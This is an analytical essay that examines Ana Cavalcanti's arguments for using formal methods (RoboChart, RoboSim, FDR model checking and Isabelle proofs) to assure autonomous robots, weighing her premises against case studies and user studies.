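# Ana Cavalcanti's arguments for formal methods in assuring autonomous robots

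## Cavalcanti's case against current robot software practice

Ana Cavalcanti is a computer scientist at the University of York who works on formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for specifying and checking software. She has applied them to mobile and autonomous robots for about ten years. She argues that engineers should design these robots' software as models with an exact mathematical meaning, then derive proofs, simulations and tests from those models. She believes the combined results can provide the evidence needed to certify a robot as safe to use.

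Cavalcanti worked on the theory of programming before she turned to robots. Her speaker page, *Ana Cavalcanti*, for the software conference FACS 2024 lists a long-term interest in refinement, where one model does only what a more abstract model allows. She also played a major part in designing Circus, a process algebra. Process algebras are mathematical languages that describe a system as processes exchanging events, and in Circus the processes also hold data. In 2003 she went to QinetiQ, a British defence technology company, on a Royal Society Industry Fellowship to work on formal methods. She held a Royal Society–Wolfson Research Merit Award from 2012 to 2017 and chaired the board of Formal Methods Europe in 2024.

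Cavalcanti's robot work began with a project named RoboCalc, whose advisory board first met in November 2015. She later took up a Royal Academy of Engineering Chair in Emerging Technologies to pursue the project's long-term aims, according to RoboStar, the centre of excellence she directs. The chair carried a mandate to create that centre, which held an event to mark its official creation in September 2024. RoboStar is also the name for the notations and techniques the centre develops. The centre now lists nine research projects and has members in Britain, Brazil, Denmark, France, Germany and Norway. A team in Manchester joined in October 2026.

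### Models, properties and ways of checking them

A model of a lift leaves out the paint and the cables and includes only what matters to its control: the car's floor and direction, whether the doors are open, and which calls are waiting. Engineers often draw such a model as a state machine, a diagram of a system's modes (standing, moving up, moving down) and the events that switch it between them. A property is a statement that should be true of the lift, such as that the car never moves with its doors open. Another common property is freedom from deadlock. A system is deadlocked when every part is waiting for some other part, so nothing more can happen.

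Simulation and testing tell engineers only about the cases they thought to try. In a simulation, a computer runs a model of the lift through a chosen scenario, such as someone on the fourth floor calling it while it is going down, and the engineers watch what it does. In testing, they feed chosen inputs to the software or the real lift and compare the response with the one they expected.

Model checking automatically searches every state that a finite model can reach for one that violates a given property. A lift in a ten-storey building has ten positions, two door settings, three directions (counting standing still) and 1,024 possible sets of waiting calls. That makes at most 61,440 states, which a computer can check quickly. With twenty storeys the figure is about 126 million. Theorem proving doesn't require searching the states one by one. An engineer writes a proof, which a computer checks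 step by step, that the car starts at rest, that the motor can start only when the doors are shut, and that the doors stay shut while it runs. It follows that the car never moves with its doors open, however tall the building.

Both methods need a semantics, an exact mathematical meaning for each construct of the notation, because a computer cannot search or reason about an ambiguous drawing. Both also verify only the model. If a worn switch signals that the doors are shut when they are open, the lift is dangerous even though the proof is correct.

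### From sketch to simulation to robot

*RoboStar Technology* (Cavalcanti, 2019), the slides for a talk at the RoboSoft meeting in London, divides current robot development into three phases. Developers first draw a state machine. Then they write controller code and run it against simulated hardware in a simulated environment. Finally, they write low-level code for the real robot. Cavalcanti lists six complaints about this approach: it is outdated, uses no models, has no tool support, is based on programming, relies on trial and error, and gives no assurance.

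Cavalcanti says current practice makes "no use of models", although its first phase consists of drawing one. She seems to mean models precise enough for a model checker, which needs every label and arrow to have a fixed meaning. Roboticists' drawings, she argues, lack that precision. One of her examples is a published state diagram for a chain of underwater vehicles that relays messages between an exploring shoal and the surface. Vehicles join the chain when it has "too few" members and leave when it has "too many", which a human reader can follow but a model checker cannot interpret. The diagram comes from a paper co-written by Jon Timmis, her collaborator on RoboCalc.

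Cavalcanti and seven co-authors from York and the Federal University of Pernambuco in Brazil give a fuller diagnosis in the chapter *RoboStar technology* (Cavalcanti, Barnett and colleagues, 2021). They write that the state machine guides whoever programs the simulation, but nothing rigorously connects the two. The simulation code, usually written for one simulator, becomes the only full account of the robot. Developers then change that code again for the real machine, partly because simulator and robot have different programming interfaces, and partly because of the reality gap, the difference between how a robot behaves in a model or simulation and in the world. Any of these changes can introduce an error, so a property observed in simulation may not hold on the robot. Developers often discover the problem late, sometimes only at deployment, and repeat the process.

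An example from the chapter shows that a sketch and a simulation can behave differently even when no one has made a mistake. In a state machine, a robot that meets an obstacle reacts at once. A simulation runs in cycles and reads its inputs once per cycle, so it does not register an obstacle that appears between readings until the next one. The two agree only on the assumption that nothing happens between readings, which someone who codes the simulation by hand may never write down.

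In an interview published in February 2025 in Scientific Computing World's *Laboratory Informatics Guide 2025*, Cavalcanti said that "programming should be the last stage of the software engineering process." She compared software engineering with civil engineering, where engineers draw up a computer-aided design and check it before anyone builds anything. They can prove, for example, that the pipes will support the pressure and flow that a tap requires. She argued that robot developers should likewise write a model, check whether it can deadlock, and only then generate code from it. They should use the same code for simulation and deployment, which removes one source of error. Deadlock matters for safety, she said, because a robot that freezes on the steps of a hospital may fall and hurt someone.

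The comparison with plumbing works well as advice about the order of work, but less well for the knowledge that the design relies on. The calculation about the tap uses hydraulics that engineers have measured for generations, whereas a laboratory robot shares its space with people and, as Cavalcanti stresses in the same interview, cannot predict when one of them will step in front of it. Software does have the advantage that a tool can produce the finished product directly from the design.

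Cavalcanti calls her diagnosis a generalisation and says she is "always cautious about that", with reason. For the claim that roboticists use state machines without a formal semantics, the chapter cites four papers about particular robot languages and frameworks, none of which is a survey of what developers do. One of the four describes RAFCON, a graphical tool from DLR, the German Aerospace Center. Its developer Sebastian Brunner also spoke at RoboSoft, and his abstract in the University of York's *Talks* describes hierarchical state machines with their own formal notation, whose properties a model checker called Divine can verify. RAFCON also executes the state machines, so at the level of tasks there is no separate program that could differ from the diagram. The tool has controlled a robot that set out seismometers on Mount Etna. Cavalcanti's criticism does not fit every laboratory, and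 it fits best where the diagram is a figure in a paper and the code is separate.

### The argument as premises

Cavalcanti has not laid her argument out in numbered steps, but the slides, the chapter and the interview between them yield four premises.

1. Robots can injure people, so anyone who puts one to use needs evidence about its software.
2. Writing code first and correcting it by trial and error does not supply that evidence.
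3. General-purpose formal methods cost too much and scale too poorly in robotics, so roboticists need notations specialised to their field.
4. No single technique suffices, so proof, simulation and testing must share one semantics.

She concludes that the combined results can support the certification of a robot as safe to use.

The easiest part of Cavalcanti's case to accept is that robots can endanger people. She and her colleagues point out that a robot strong enough to help an elderly person out of a chair is also strong enough to hurt that person. They add that software is a key factor, though only one of many, in whether a robot deserves trust.

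The claim that code-first practice cannot supply the evidence is more open to dispute. The chapter's reason is that simulation is a form of testing, and testing cannot guarantee a property. This is true, but regulators may not ask for a guarantee. Zeyn Saigol of the Connected Places Catapult, a British transport innovation body, told RoboSoft that existing certification processes do not suit autonomous vehicles. In his abstract for the University of York meeting, he nonetheless proposes an incremental remedy of keeping the current test tools, adding simulation, and defining test cases as scenarios that people can understand. Model-based methods might follow later, after a cultural shift towards transparency. If regulators take that path, they could certify a vehicle without any proof, and Cavalcanti would have to show that proof adds something they should want.

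In the third premise, she criticises her own field. According to the chapter, general-purpose formal techniques have proved useful in robotics, but their cost and scalability "do not indicate a clear prospect of wide practical application". She attributes this to a lack of specialisation and the difficulty of automation. She proposes using a domain-specific notation, a modelling language restricted to the concepts of one field. The restrictions simplify the semantics, and a tool can then generate the mathematics and hide it from the roboticist. RoboStar's two main notations of this kind are RoboChart, for designs, and RoboSim, for simulations.

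There is also some evidence against the premise. Kerstin Eder of the University of Bristol reported to RoboSoft on robot navigation algorithms coded in SPARK, a general-purpose language for safety-critical software. Tools automatically discharged 97% of the proof obligations (the individual facts that a proof of the program requires), and the programs performed about as well as the original versions, which had bugs. So an off-the-shelf method is already practical for some components, although the bugs in the originals tend to support Cavalcanti's criticism of code-first practice. Where general tools do fail, separate evidence is still needed to show that specialised ones will be practical.

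The fourth premise is that simulation, proof and testing have different roles. Roboticists seldom have a complete specification of how a robot should behave, because so much depends on its body and surroundings. Simulation helps them find out whether a design does what they want. It can also save them a week of trying to prove something false. Once simulation suggests that a property holds, a proof can confirm it. Tests on the real robot then check that the assumptions about the world hold and that generating the code introduced no errors. When Scientific Computing World asked whether proof could take over entirely, Cavalcanti answered, "No, I don't believe that." Robots wear out and develop faults, but she wants to use proof to find problems earlier and give stronger guarantees.

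Many people in the field, including Eder, would agree that techniques should be combined. Cavalcanti's position differs in requiring them to share a single semantics. If two tools could give different answers about whether the same diagram deadlocks, nobody could combine their results. RoboStar therefore treats one mathematical account of each RoboChart model as definitive and writes it in CSP (Communicating Sequential Processes), a mathematical language for interacting processes. In 2021 the group was still establishing that its accounts of timing and probability were consistent with each other.

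Cavalcanti states her conclusion boldly in the 2019 slides, where the flowchart ends with a bundle of code, proofs, test results, assumptions and restrictions on the environment, stamped "certified for safe use". More cautiously, she and her colleagues promise "evidence of quality" and a developer who can demonstrate that the controller has certain essential properties. They also accept that full verification of a robot's software is beyond the state of the art. Her premises support only the more cautious claim, because a regulator has to judge the whole machine in its intended use.

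### RoboSoft and the 2021 volume

The chapter belongs to a book that grew out of RoboSoft, a meeting held at the Royal Academy of Engineering in London on 13 and 14 November 2019. Its organisers, in University of York's *RoboSoft*, called safety a limiting factor for many uses of robots. They aimed to bring researchers, developers and regulators together, and promised to publish a compendium with a research agenda. More than 100 people from 70 institutions came for fifteen talks and a panel on ethics and regulation, according to RoboStar's *Edited book on Software Engineering for Robotics*. The resulting book, *Software Engineering for Robotics* (Cavalcanti, Dongol and colleagues, 2021), has fourteen chapters, the last of them on the panel.

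Cavalcanti edited the book with four others, but it is not a statement of her position. Three chapters present RoboStar work: her own, one on testing from RoboChart models, and one on modelling uncertainty with probability. Most of the others are by researchers with their own programmes. Christian Schlegel of the Technische Hochschule Ulm shares her enthusiasm for models but uses them mainly to help different suppliers build components that fit together, each with a data sheet. Gusz Eiben of the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam proposes evolving robots, including their bodies. In one of Eiben's scenarios, people validate a design after evolution has produced it. In another, the robot population keeps evolving on a distant planet without direct oversight, so there would be no settled design to model in advance.

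Michael Fisher, then at the University of Liverpool, has a different concern. In the slides for his talk *Verifiable Autonomy and Responsible Robotics*, Fisher (2019) split trustworthiness into reliability and "beneficiality", meaning whether the robot is trying to help people or harm them. He therefore wants to verify the reasons behind a robot's choices, and builds the robot around a software agent whose decisions engineers can inspect. A robot could be free of deadlock and keep to its speed limit while pursuing a bad goal. The book's chapter of the same title also contains the objection that a mathematical model cannot capture the physical world. Cavalcanti and her co-authors accept this, and answer that RoboWorld, their restricted English for describing a robot's surroundings, records the assumptions a proof depends on.

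Félix Ingrand of the French laboratory LAAS-CNRS, who spoke just before Cavalcanti on the programme, offered the most direct alternative. In *Verification of Autonomous Robots* (Ingrand, 2019), he described his method as that of a "humble" roboticist working from the bottom up. He thinks complete verification of an autonomous robot's software is out of reach for now and prefers to check what can be checked in components that already run. His group has built such components for over twenty years with a framework called GenoM. Its designers realised only recently that GenoM's specifications were rigorous enough for a tool to generate formal models from them automatically. Roboticists who already use GenoM therefore get verification from descriptions they had to write anyway. RoboChart lets a developer work at a more abstract level, before any code exists, but Cavalcanti and her co-authors acknowledge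 that it demands "extra modelling effort from users".

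## Notations built for robots, and whether roboticists will use them

Cavalcanti's third premise is that a language restricted to robotics is easier to verify than a general-purpose one, and that roboticists will find it practical. The design of RoboChart and RoboSim gives some support to the first claim. Evidence for the second is scarce, and much of it comes from studies of other tools.

### A robot in RoboChart

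In *RoboChart and RoboTool*, a tutorial for new users, Miyazawa, Ribeiro and Cavalcanti design a robot that drives forward until it meets an obstacle, turns, and drives on. The whole design is a module, which joins exactly one robotic platform to one or more controllers. The platform is an abstraction of the physical robot that lists only what the software can use, in this case an event called obstacle, raised by the sensors, and an operation called move. It doesn't specify wheels or lasers, so the same design suits any robot that can detect obstacles and move.

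A controller contains one or more state machines, which may run in parallel. This robot needs one machine with two states, Moving and Turning. The machine calls move(10,0) when it enters Moving. An obstacle event takes it to Turning, and it returns to Moving after six time units. The six appears in the tutorial as 180/30, presumably the time for half a turn at 30 degrees per unit.

The condition on the turn is one of RoboChart's time features, which also include deadlines and time budgets. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) lists another addition to ordinary state machines, the probabilistic junction, a branching point where the machine takes each path with a stated probability. RoboTool, the software for editing RoboChart models, can translate them for PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities.

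### From the diagram to CSP

When the diagram is well formed, RoboTool writes its meaning in CSP to a folder in the user's project. Each obstacle event and each call to move becomes a CSP event. One version of the output ignores time, and the other has an extra event, tock, that marks the passing of one time unit, so the robot's turn lasts six tocks. RoboTool also writes a file of standard checks for the model checker FDR, such as whether the model can deadlock, which the user runs by pressing a button. If a check fails, FDR displays a sequence of events that leads to the fault.

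Other checks compare the model with a specification by refinement. In the simplest version, the traces model, a process is represented by its traces, the finite sequences of events that it can perform. An implementation Q refines a specification P when every trace of Q is also a trace of P:

traces(Q) ⊆ traces(P)

Suppose the specification allows any behaviour in which the next event after each obstacle is a call to move. The tutorial's state machine refines this specification. If a faulty machine could accept two obstacles in a row, FDR would report the trace "move, obstacle, obstacle", which the specification does not allow.

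Traces refinement rules out forbidden behaviour, but it cannot show that required behaviour happens. A robot that stopped for good at its first obstacle would pass, because "move, obstacle" is a permitted trace. RoboTool therefore checks for deadlock in a richer model, failures-divergences, which also records the events a process can refuse and whether it can run for ever without a visible event. If the machine cannot deadlock, terminate or run for ever without a visible event, some event must follow the obstacle, and the traces check permits only a call to move.

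Cavalcanti wants to hide this mathematics from roboticists, and RoboTool does so for routine checks. Users can write an assertion in restricted English that names a machine and adds "is deterministic". But Miyazawa and colleagues say that users must write more complex properties in CSP, which requires understanding how RoboTool structures and names the generated processes. FDR also cannot handle real numbers, so users have to replace measurements with a small, sensibly chosen range of integers.

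The group has since worked on both stating properties and understanding results. It developed a notation for properties called RoboCert, which Yasmeen Rafiq of RoboStar's Sheffield team used for the safety requirements of a robot that helps people dress, according to the abstracts of RoboStar's 2024 exhibition. Cavalcanti and colleagues wrote in 2021 that they needed an animator, a tool that steps through a diagram event by event, to help users understand results. *Formally Verified Animation for RoboChart using Interaction Trees* (2023) presented one.

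### The same robot in RoboSim

RoboSim keeps the module, controllers and state machines but runs the machines in cycles. In each cycle, the simulation reads its inputs, processes them, produces its outputs and advances the clock. The obstacle event becomes a condition for the move to Turning rather than its direct trigger. The condition is true if the latest reading of the inputs included an obstacle. If it is false, the machine raises an event called exec, which ends the processing for that cycle.

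Suppose a cycle lasts two time units, so the simulation reads its inputs at times 0, 2, 4 and so on. If an obstacle appears at time 7, the RoboChart machine enters Turning at 7 and leaves at 13. The RoboSim machine enters at 8 and leaves at 14, so it drives towards the obstacle for one time unit longer. If the obstacle appeared at 8 instead, both machines would enter and leave Turning at the same times.

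A RoboSim model that RoboTool generates from a RoboChart model keeps the properties already proved, including deadlines, as long as events happen only at the sampling times. But real obstacles can appear between sampling times. A robot travelling at one metre per second with a cycle of a tenth of a second could move almost ten centimetres before its software registered one. An engineer has to decide, outside the proof, whether that matters for a particular robot.

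Some RoboChart models cannot run in cycles. RoboTool finds them with a schedulability check, which adds the assumptions of a simulation to the model and looks for deadlock. One assumption is that the software calls each operation at most once per cycle. For example, a designer might make the robot brake with move(0,0) and then turn with move(0,30), and mark both calls as urgent, meaning that no time may pass before they happen. The second call cannot happen in the same cycle as the first, because both use move, and it cannot wait for the next cycle, because it is urgent. The model deadlocks, and the designer has to revise it, perhaps by allowing time between the two calls. A programmer who coded the simulation by hand might have delayed the second call without recording that the simulation now differed from the design.

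### The case for small languages

Engineers can already draw state machines in UML (Unified Modelling Language), a standard set of software diagrams; SysML, a related notation for whole systems; and Stateflow, a commercial tool for simulating state machines. Cavalcanti and colleagues give three reasons for designing smaller languages.

RoboChart and RoboSim have restrictions that simplify their semantics. In RoboChart, no transition may cross the boundary of a state that contains other states, so the meaning of the inner machine does not depend on transitions from elsewhere in the diagram. RoboSim restricts execution within a cycle. If two events arrive in the same cycle, RoboSim executes the machine once with both inputs available, whereas Stateflow may execute it twice, once for each event.

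A simpler semantics in turn makes proof easier, and because the tool's designers know what kind of model to expect, they can optimise the generated mathematics in ways that would not work for every UML diagram. The third reason is that developers using RoboChart must separate the platform from the controllers and say how they communicate, while developers using a general language have to invent a structure themselves.

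General languages can also have an exact semantics. Cavalcanti co-wrote a comprehensive one for SysML, in a language similar to CSP. RoboStar's *Speakers and contributors*, a page for its 2026 summer school, describes her work as distinctive for covering "practical languages, rather than idealised notations". RoboChart partly departs from that because, although it borrows the look of UML state machines, it is a new language with a small community.

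The best argument for departing from UML is that most attempts to formalise it cover only a subset of the language. Anyone who wants to verify a UML model therefore has to accept restrictions, and RoboChart builds them into the language, where the editor can enforce them. The drawback is that companies that already keep their designs in SysML or Stateflow would have to redraw them. Cavalcanti and her co-authors expect that developers could make Stateflow models verifiable by following a suitable pattern, which would spare some companies the work. They do not report verifying the same robot in both RoboChart and a general language, so the size of RoboChart's advantage is unknown.

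### Starting from what roboticists already write

Cavalcanti and Félix Ingrand both want formal models of robot software, but Ingrand derives his from the GenoM specifications that his group's roboticists already write. The templates that generate a component's code from its specification can also generate input for established verification tools such as UPPAAL, which checks models with clocks. In his abstract in the University of York's collection, Ingrand concedes that working upwards from components may be "more modest" than methods that start from a view of the whole system. But he reports encouraging results on real implementations and says engineers can build on these results to verify higher-level properties, including with monitors that run alongside the robot.

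Cavalcanti and colleagues call Ingrand's approach very successful, but they distinguish GenoM, an executable language that may contain C code, from RoboChart, a self-contained modelling language that works at several levels of abstraction. In making this comparison, they admit that modelling takes extra effort. That effort is easiest to justify for a new robot, because the developer can find a deadlock before anyone has written code. For an existing robot, the developer has to reconstruct a design from the program, as Cavalcanti's team did for the chapter's main example, an autonomous pod whose states they worked out from its source code.

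Much robot software runs on ROS (Robot Operating System), a framework in which separate programs, called nodes, exchange messages. In *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems*, Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2026) offer a way to add formal specifications to an existing ROS system. Engineers write a contract for each important node, stating what it assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees about its outputs. Inference rules combine the contracts to derive properties of the whole system, and a tool called VANDA turns the contracts into monitors that watch the running robot. The team tried the approach on a simulated nuclear inspection rover that others had developed independently.

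With their method, engineers can keep their code, but they still have to simplify the network of nodes and write the contracts by hand. Luckcuck and colleagues also note that RoboTool generates C++ but does not yet deploy it automatically in ROS. Although automatic code generation is supposed to make up for the effort of drawing the model in Cavalcanti's reply, a team that uses ROS must still do part of the work itself.

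### Evidence from users of other tools

In the 2021 chapter, Cavalcanti and colleagues noted that MissionLab, a system for planning military robot missions, had been the subject of usability studies, but that such studies for RoboChart and RoboSim "are not available yet". None appears to have been published since. *Formally Verified Animation for RoboChart using Interaction Trees* repeats RoboStar's claim that its notations are familiar to roboticists. This is plausible for the diagrams, but nobody seems to have tested whether roboticists can use them to find and fix a fault.

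The closest comparison is with Verum Dezyne, a commercial tool for embedded software. Dezyne also gives engineers a restricted language, translates it into a process algebra that they don't see, checks the result automatically and generates code. In *Reality Check on Formal Methods in Industry*, Chiari, Camilli and colleagues (2025) interviewed seven practitioners who used it at companies including ASML and Philips. All seven said it was difficult to use, particularly to learn, although the researchers had described its learning curve as "arguably quite flat" for experienced programmers. Four considered it scalable. All seven thought that formal methods shortened the time to market, but five thought a complex system could be assessed without them.

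Verum's management chose the candidates for interview, and one of the study's authors works for Verum. The selection probably favoured satisfied customers, which makes their praise weaker evidence and their unanimous complaint about difficulty stronger evidence. The study did not test RoboStar, and RoboChart's diagrams may be easier to learn than Dezyne's textual language, but the study suggests that hiding the process algebra is not enough to make a tool easy.

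Another obstacle is the difficulty of understanding formal notations and verification results. *A user study for evaluation of formal verification results and their explanation* (Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 41 engineers in Bosch's automotive business. Of these, 44% found formal notations hard to understand and 34% found them easy. Even among the eleven who rated themselves experts, five found them hard and three easy. The engineers were still interested in using formal methods. One verification expert said that model checking had revealed possibly critical errors in small state machines for autonomous driving that conventional testing would never have found.

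Thirteen engineers then took part in an experiment. They first tried to diagnose a fault in an airbag system from a model checker's raw output. After watching a video about the researchers' method for explaining such output, they used the method to diagnose a fault in a power steering system. Most said the explanations helped them understand better and more quickly. The experiment had no control group, and the second task involved a different system, so practice or an easier problem could account for some of the improvement.

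Kaleeswaran and colleagues did not test RoboStar either, and many of the comments they collected concern temporal logic, a textual notation that RoboChart's users can usually avoid. Their survey supports Cavalcanti's decision to keep formulas away from engineers. Their experiment raises a question for her, though, because RoboTool's users also have to interpret the sequences of events that FDR produces. She and her co-authors say the relationship between these sequences and the diagrams is simple. A study like the one at Bosch, preferably with a control group, could show whether roboticists agree.

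### Industrial use and training

The industrial record consists mainly of collaborations. In an early example reported by RoboStar, researchers at the University of Agder in Norway used RoboTool to model the high-voltage controller of an industrial painting robot and analyse its safety-critical properties. The team has since applied the tools to agricultural robots. Its leader, David Anisi, previously spent more than a decade in research and development at ABB, which makes industrial robots. ClearSy, a French specialist in safety-critical systems, has worked with the York and Brazilian teams on a firefighting drone. Mark Chattington, an engineer from Thales, joined RoboStar part-time until December 2022 to study robots that work with people, and the UK Atomic Energy Authority co-funds doctoral research on robots that handle hazardous substances.

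These projects show that engineers can apply RoboStar's tools to industrial problems when its researchers are involved. Anisi leads one of the centre's branches, and ClearSy's research director, Thierry Lecomte, leads another. RoboStar does not appear to have reported any manufacturer adopting RoboTool independently and using it on a product for sale. Its 2024 exhibition attracted about a dozen outside organisations, but many of their speakers described their own work. Shadow Robot, for instance, talked about a robot hand it had built with Google DeepMind.

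Training has grown steadily. Members of the group gave tutorials on RoboChart at a theoretical computer science conference in 2021 and on RoboStar's tools at the Brazilian Symposium on Formal Methods in 2022, and they have taught at summer schools in China. RoboStar announced its own summer school for 29 June to 2 July 2026, with eight modules on modelling, simulation, deployment and assurance. The two conference tutorials reached audiences that already had some interest in the mathematics. Cavalcanti has also spoken at workshops of the main robotics conferences, IROS and ICRA, though attending a talk takes less commitment than taking a course.

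Some members of the group recognise the barrier. Holly Hendry of RoboStar wrote in her abstract for the RoboStar exhibition that existing technologies for modelling robots that work with people demand "extensive technical knowledge". Experts in human behaviour are unlikely to have it, so she was developing a notation for them based on UML sequence diagrams. There are also practical obstacles. According to Miyazawa and colleagues, RoboTool runs on Windows and macOS, but its developers actively maintain it only for Linux, and a diagram can lose its formatting when a user opens it on another operating system.

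### AI that writes the code

AI systems that write programs from plain English descriptions challenge the model-first approach that Cavalcanti recommended to Scientific Computing World, because roboticists can use them to avoid hand coding without building a model first. She does not appear to have commented publicly on this use of AI. Her talks on AI have been about robots with learned components, which is a separate problem.

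Cavalcanti's objection to code-first development seems to apply whoever writes the code, since without a precise design a checker has little to compare the program with. AI could reduce the work her own method requires by drafting the models. RoboStar lists the automatic generation of formal specifications among the research interests of her colleague Augusto Sampaio, and another colleague, Hendry, is now experimenting with AI in formal verification.

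If language models can draft RoboChart reliably, the extra modelling effort will become a weaker reason to prefer GenoM or plain code. Someone would still have to decide whether the draft describes the intended robot, because a model can be free of deadlock even if its robot drives forward forever and ignores every obstacle.

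## What proof shows, how far it scales, and robots that learn

Even when a model describes the intended robot, the checks can all succeed and still miss a fault. The main example in the 2021 chapter by Cavalcanti and colleagues illustrates this, although they do not use it to make this point. It concerns a self-driving vehicle, or pod, whose software came from the Connected Places Catapult. The pod follows a fixed route and keeps to the local speed limit, but it does not react to obstacles. A safety driver does that, using a dead man's handle to limit the pod's speed or stop it.

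### A speed limit from a handle

The pod's main controller contains thirteen state machines, one of which turns the position of the handle into a speed limit. It receives a reading r and compares it with a minimum and a maximum, which the chapter's pseudocode sets to 100 and 500. The rule has three branches:

- If r is below the minimum, the limit is 0.
- If r is above the minimum and below the maximum, the limit is (r − minimum) / (maximum − minimum).
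- In every other case, the limit is 1.

A reading of 300 therefore gives a limit of 0.5. Another machine applies the limit to the speed the route-following software requests, so 0 presumably means stop and 1 means no reduction.

Cavalcanti's team used the model checker FDR to check eight properties of this machine. Five are general: it always responds the same way to the same history, it cannot deadlock, it cannot run forever without a visible event, it does not terminate, and it can reach every state in its diagram. The other three are specific to the handle: every reading must lead directly to a speed limit, the limit must never exceed a given maximum, and it must never fall below zero. The chapter's summary table has a tick for all eight, with and without time.

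The machine's diagram has six named states, but in the timed version each of the first four checks covered 1,231,879 states and 2,033,497 transitions. The number is so much larger because a state in FDR's search includes the value of every variable and the position of every CSP process that gives the diagram its meaning. The total would have been far higher if the team had not replaced the real numbers with the five integers from −2 to 2, with −1 and 1 as the handle's minimum and maximum.

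The published results are inconsistent about whether the machine can reach Scale, the state that computes the limits between 0 and 1. A screenshot of RoboTool's report on the timed version gives "false", but the summary table has a tick for reaching every state. The model supports the table, because a reading of 0 lies between −1 and 1 and should lead to Scale. The screenshot may come from an earlier run, but the chapter does not explain the difference. If the machine could not reach Scale, the checks on the size of the limit never tested the formula. Even if it could, the correct limit for a reading of 0 is one half, which the five integers cannot represent.

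The printed rule also appears to have a fault that none of the eight properties covers. A reading of exactly 100 is neither below the minimum nor above it, so it falls through to the last branch, which gives a limit of 1. A reading of 99 gives 0, and 101 gives 0.0025. A driver who moved the handle slowly through 100 could briefly remove the limit. This is an inference from the listing, and the RoboChart diagram has the same conditions. Cavalcanti and colleagues do not mention the fault, and they describe the pseudocode only as representative of the implementation, so the real vehicle may behave differently.

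All the checks can still pass, because a limit of 1 is within the permitted bounds. A machine that output 1 for every reading could pass all eight, although its handle would never slow the pod. FDR could have found the fault if someone had specified that the limit must never fall as the reading rises. This check should work even with the five integers, since a reading of −1 gives a limit of 1 and a reading of 0 gives a lower one.

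### State explosion and smaller models

The number of states tends to multiply as a model grows, as it did for the lift in a taller building. Engineers call this state explosion. Two independent machines the size of the pod's handle component would have about 1.5 trillion combined states. *Formally Verified Animation for RoboChart using Interaction Trees* reports that the version of FDR that runs on a computer cluster can handle about a trillion states after compression merges equivalent ones. Machines that communicate usually reach fewer combinations because they wait for each other, but the pod's controller has thirteen such machines.

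Engineers can keep the search small by leaving details out of the model. Murray, Anisi and colleagues, including Cavalcanti, did so in *Model Checking and Verification of Synchronisation Properties of Cobot Welding* (2024) for a commercial welding system made by Pioneer Robotics in Norway. The system consists of a cobot (a robot arm designed to work near people) and a turntable that turns the workpiece. The two must move in step, but they sometimes failed to at corners and left irregular welds that someone had to repair by hand.

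The team modelled the software that chooses and issues movement commands. They reduced the arm's six joints to two, limited distances to −1, 0 and 1, and allowed the arm four waypoints and the turntable two. The largest check then covered 5,060 states and took about 15 seconds, nearly all of it spent compiling the model.

The team ran seven checks under two assumptions about time. All seven passed when every command arrived before its target time, but six failed when a target time could already have passed. The team concluded that the command software worked as long as the hardware kept to its schedule, so they suspected the hardware. After they recalibrated the system, the weld at a difficult corner improved markedly.

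The six failures followed largely from how the model was built. Its machines stop when a target time has passed, so a check that they never stop was bound to fail once the model allowed late targets. The model could not show whether the real arm was late. Its useful result was the first, which ruled out the command software as the source of the fault under stated assumptions, so the engineers looked elsewhere. The evidence of improvement is a photograph of a weld, with no count of faulty welds before and after. Murray and colleagues warn that simplifications must not hide the errors engineers are looking for.

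### Proving one machine at a time

Cavalcanti's longer-term answer to state explosion is theorem proving, which she and her co-authors called their plan for larger models in 2021. Some of her York colleagues put the case more strongly in *Automated Compositional Verification for Robotic State Machines using Isabelle/HOL*, writing that "due to state explosion, the application of model checking does not scale."

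RoboStar uses a theorem prover called Isabelle. In an early paper using it, *Automating Verification of State Machines with Reactive Designs and Isabelle/UTP* (2018), Cavalcanti and four colleagues showed how to prove deadlock freedom automatically for a subset of RoboChart's state machines. The paper did not deal with variables that several machines share. Another machine can change such a variable at any moment, so proving something about one machine requires reasoning about the others.

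*Automated Verification of Robot Software Models with Assume-Guarantee Reasoning in Isabelle/HOL* (Yan, Ballenghien and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem. Cavalcanti is again a co-author, and Fang Yan presented the work in Lisbon in July 2026, according to RoboStar. In assume-guarantee reasoning, an engineer states an invariant, a condition on the variables that should always hold. The proof assumes that the rest of the system preserves the invariant and shows, without building the combined state space, that the machine being verified preserves it too.

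Their simplest example is a robot that moves towards a destination one step at a time. The variable obs is 1 if there is an obstacle and −1 if there is none, pos is the robot's position, and dest is its destination. The invariant is:

(obs = 1 or obs = −1) and pos ≤ dest

The proof must show that, in every state except a final one, any values that satisfy the invariant allow at least one transition, and that the values after the transition also satisfy the invariant. In the state Detect, one transition requires obs = 1 and the other requires obs = −1, so exactly one is available. In the state Move, the robot has either arrived or has pos < dest. If pos < dest, the robot adds one to pos, which still cannot exceed dest. The argument is the same whether the destination is ten steps away or ten million. Without the invariant the proof fails, and Isabelle finds a counterexample in which obs is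 3 and no transition is available.

The team also tried the method on three larger models. The first, developed by an industrial partner, is a safety monitor for an underwater vehicle, with 5 states and 18 transitions. FDR ran out of memory on it even after the team replaced its real-number variables with five integers, whereas the proof in Isabelle took about four seconds. The second is the planner of a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, with 9 states and 13 transitions. The first proof failed, and the tool found that the planner would be stuck if its minimum rotation were −1 and its maximum 0. The proof succeeded after the team revised the conditions on the transitions. The third is the gas-analysis part of a chemical detector, with 6 states and 7 transitions. Across all four examples, the proofs took between 0.4 and 4 seconds on a powerful laptop and averaged 1.4 seconds. Yan and colleagues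 report that FDR can be 100 times slower on the more complex models.

These results are good evidence that theorem proving can cope with large or infinite ranges of data, but weaker evidence that it can cope with large numbers of machines. So far the method proves only deadlock freedom, for the transitions of one machine at a time, and it assumes that every incoming event is available, so two machines could each pass and still deadlock together. Engineers also have to supply the invariants, and someone must show that the rest of the robot preserves them. Yan and colleagues leave whole controllers and interacting components to future work, so the method has yet to be tested on a system like the pod's, with thirteen connected machines.

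### Cheaper proofs and the choice of properties

The automation in the 2026 work comes from conventional proof methods, and Yan and colleagues state that they used generative AI only to polish their text. Other researchers are combining AI with the same tools. *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding* (2026) describes a way to check safety-critical software written by AI, using RoboChart state machines as an intermediate step. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, checks individual transitions against their contracts. FDR checks the complete state machine's behaviour, and Isabelle proves deadlock freedom and invariants.

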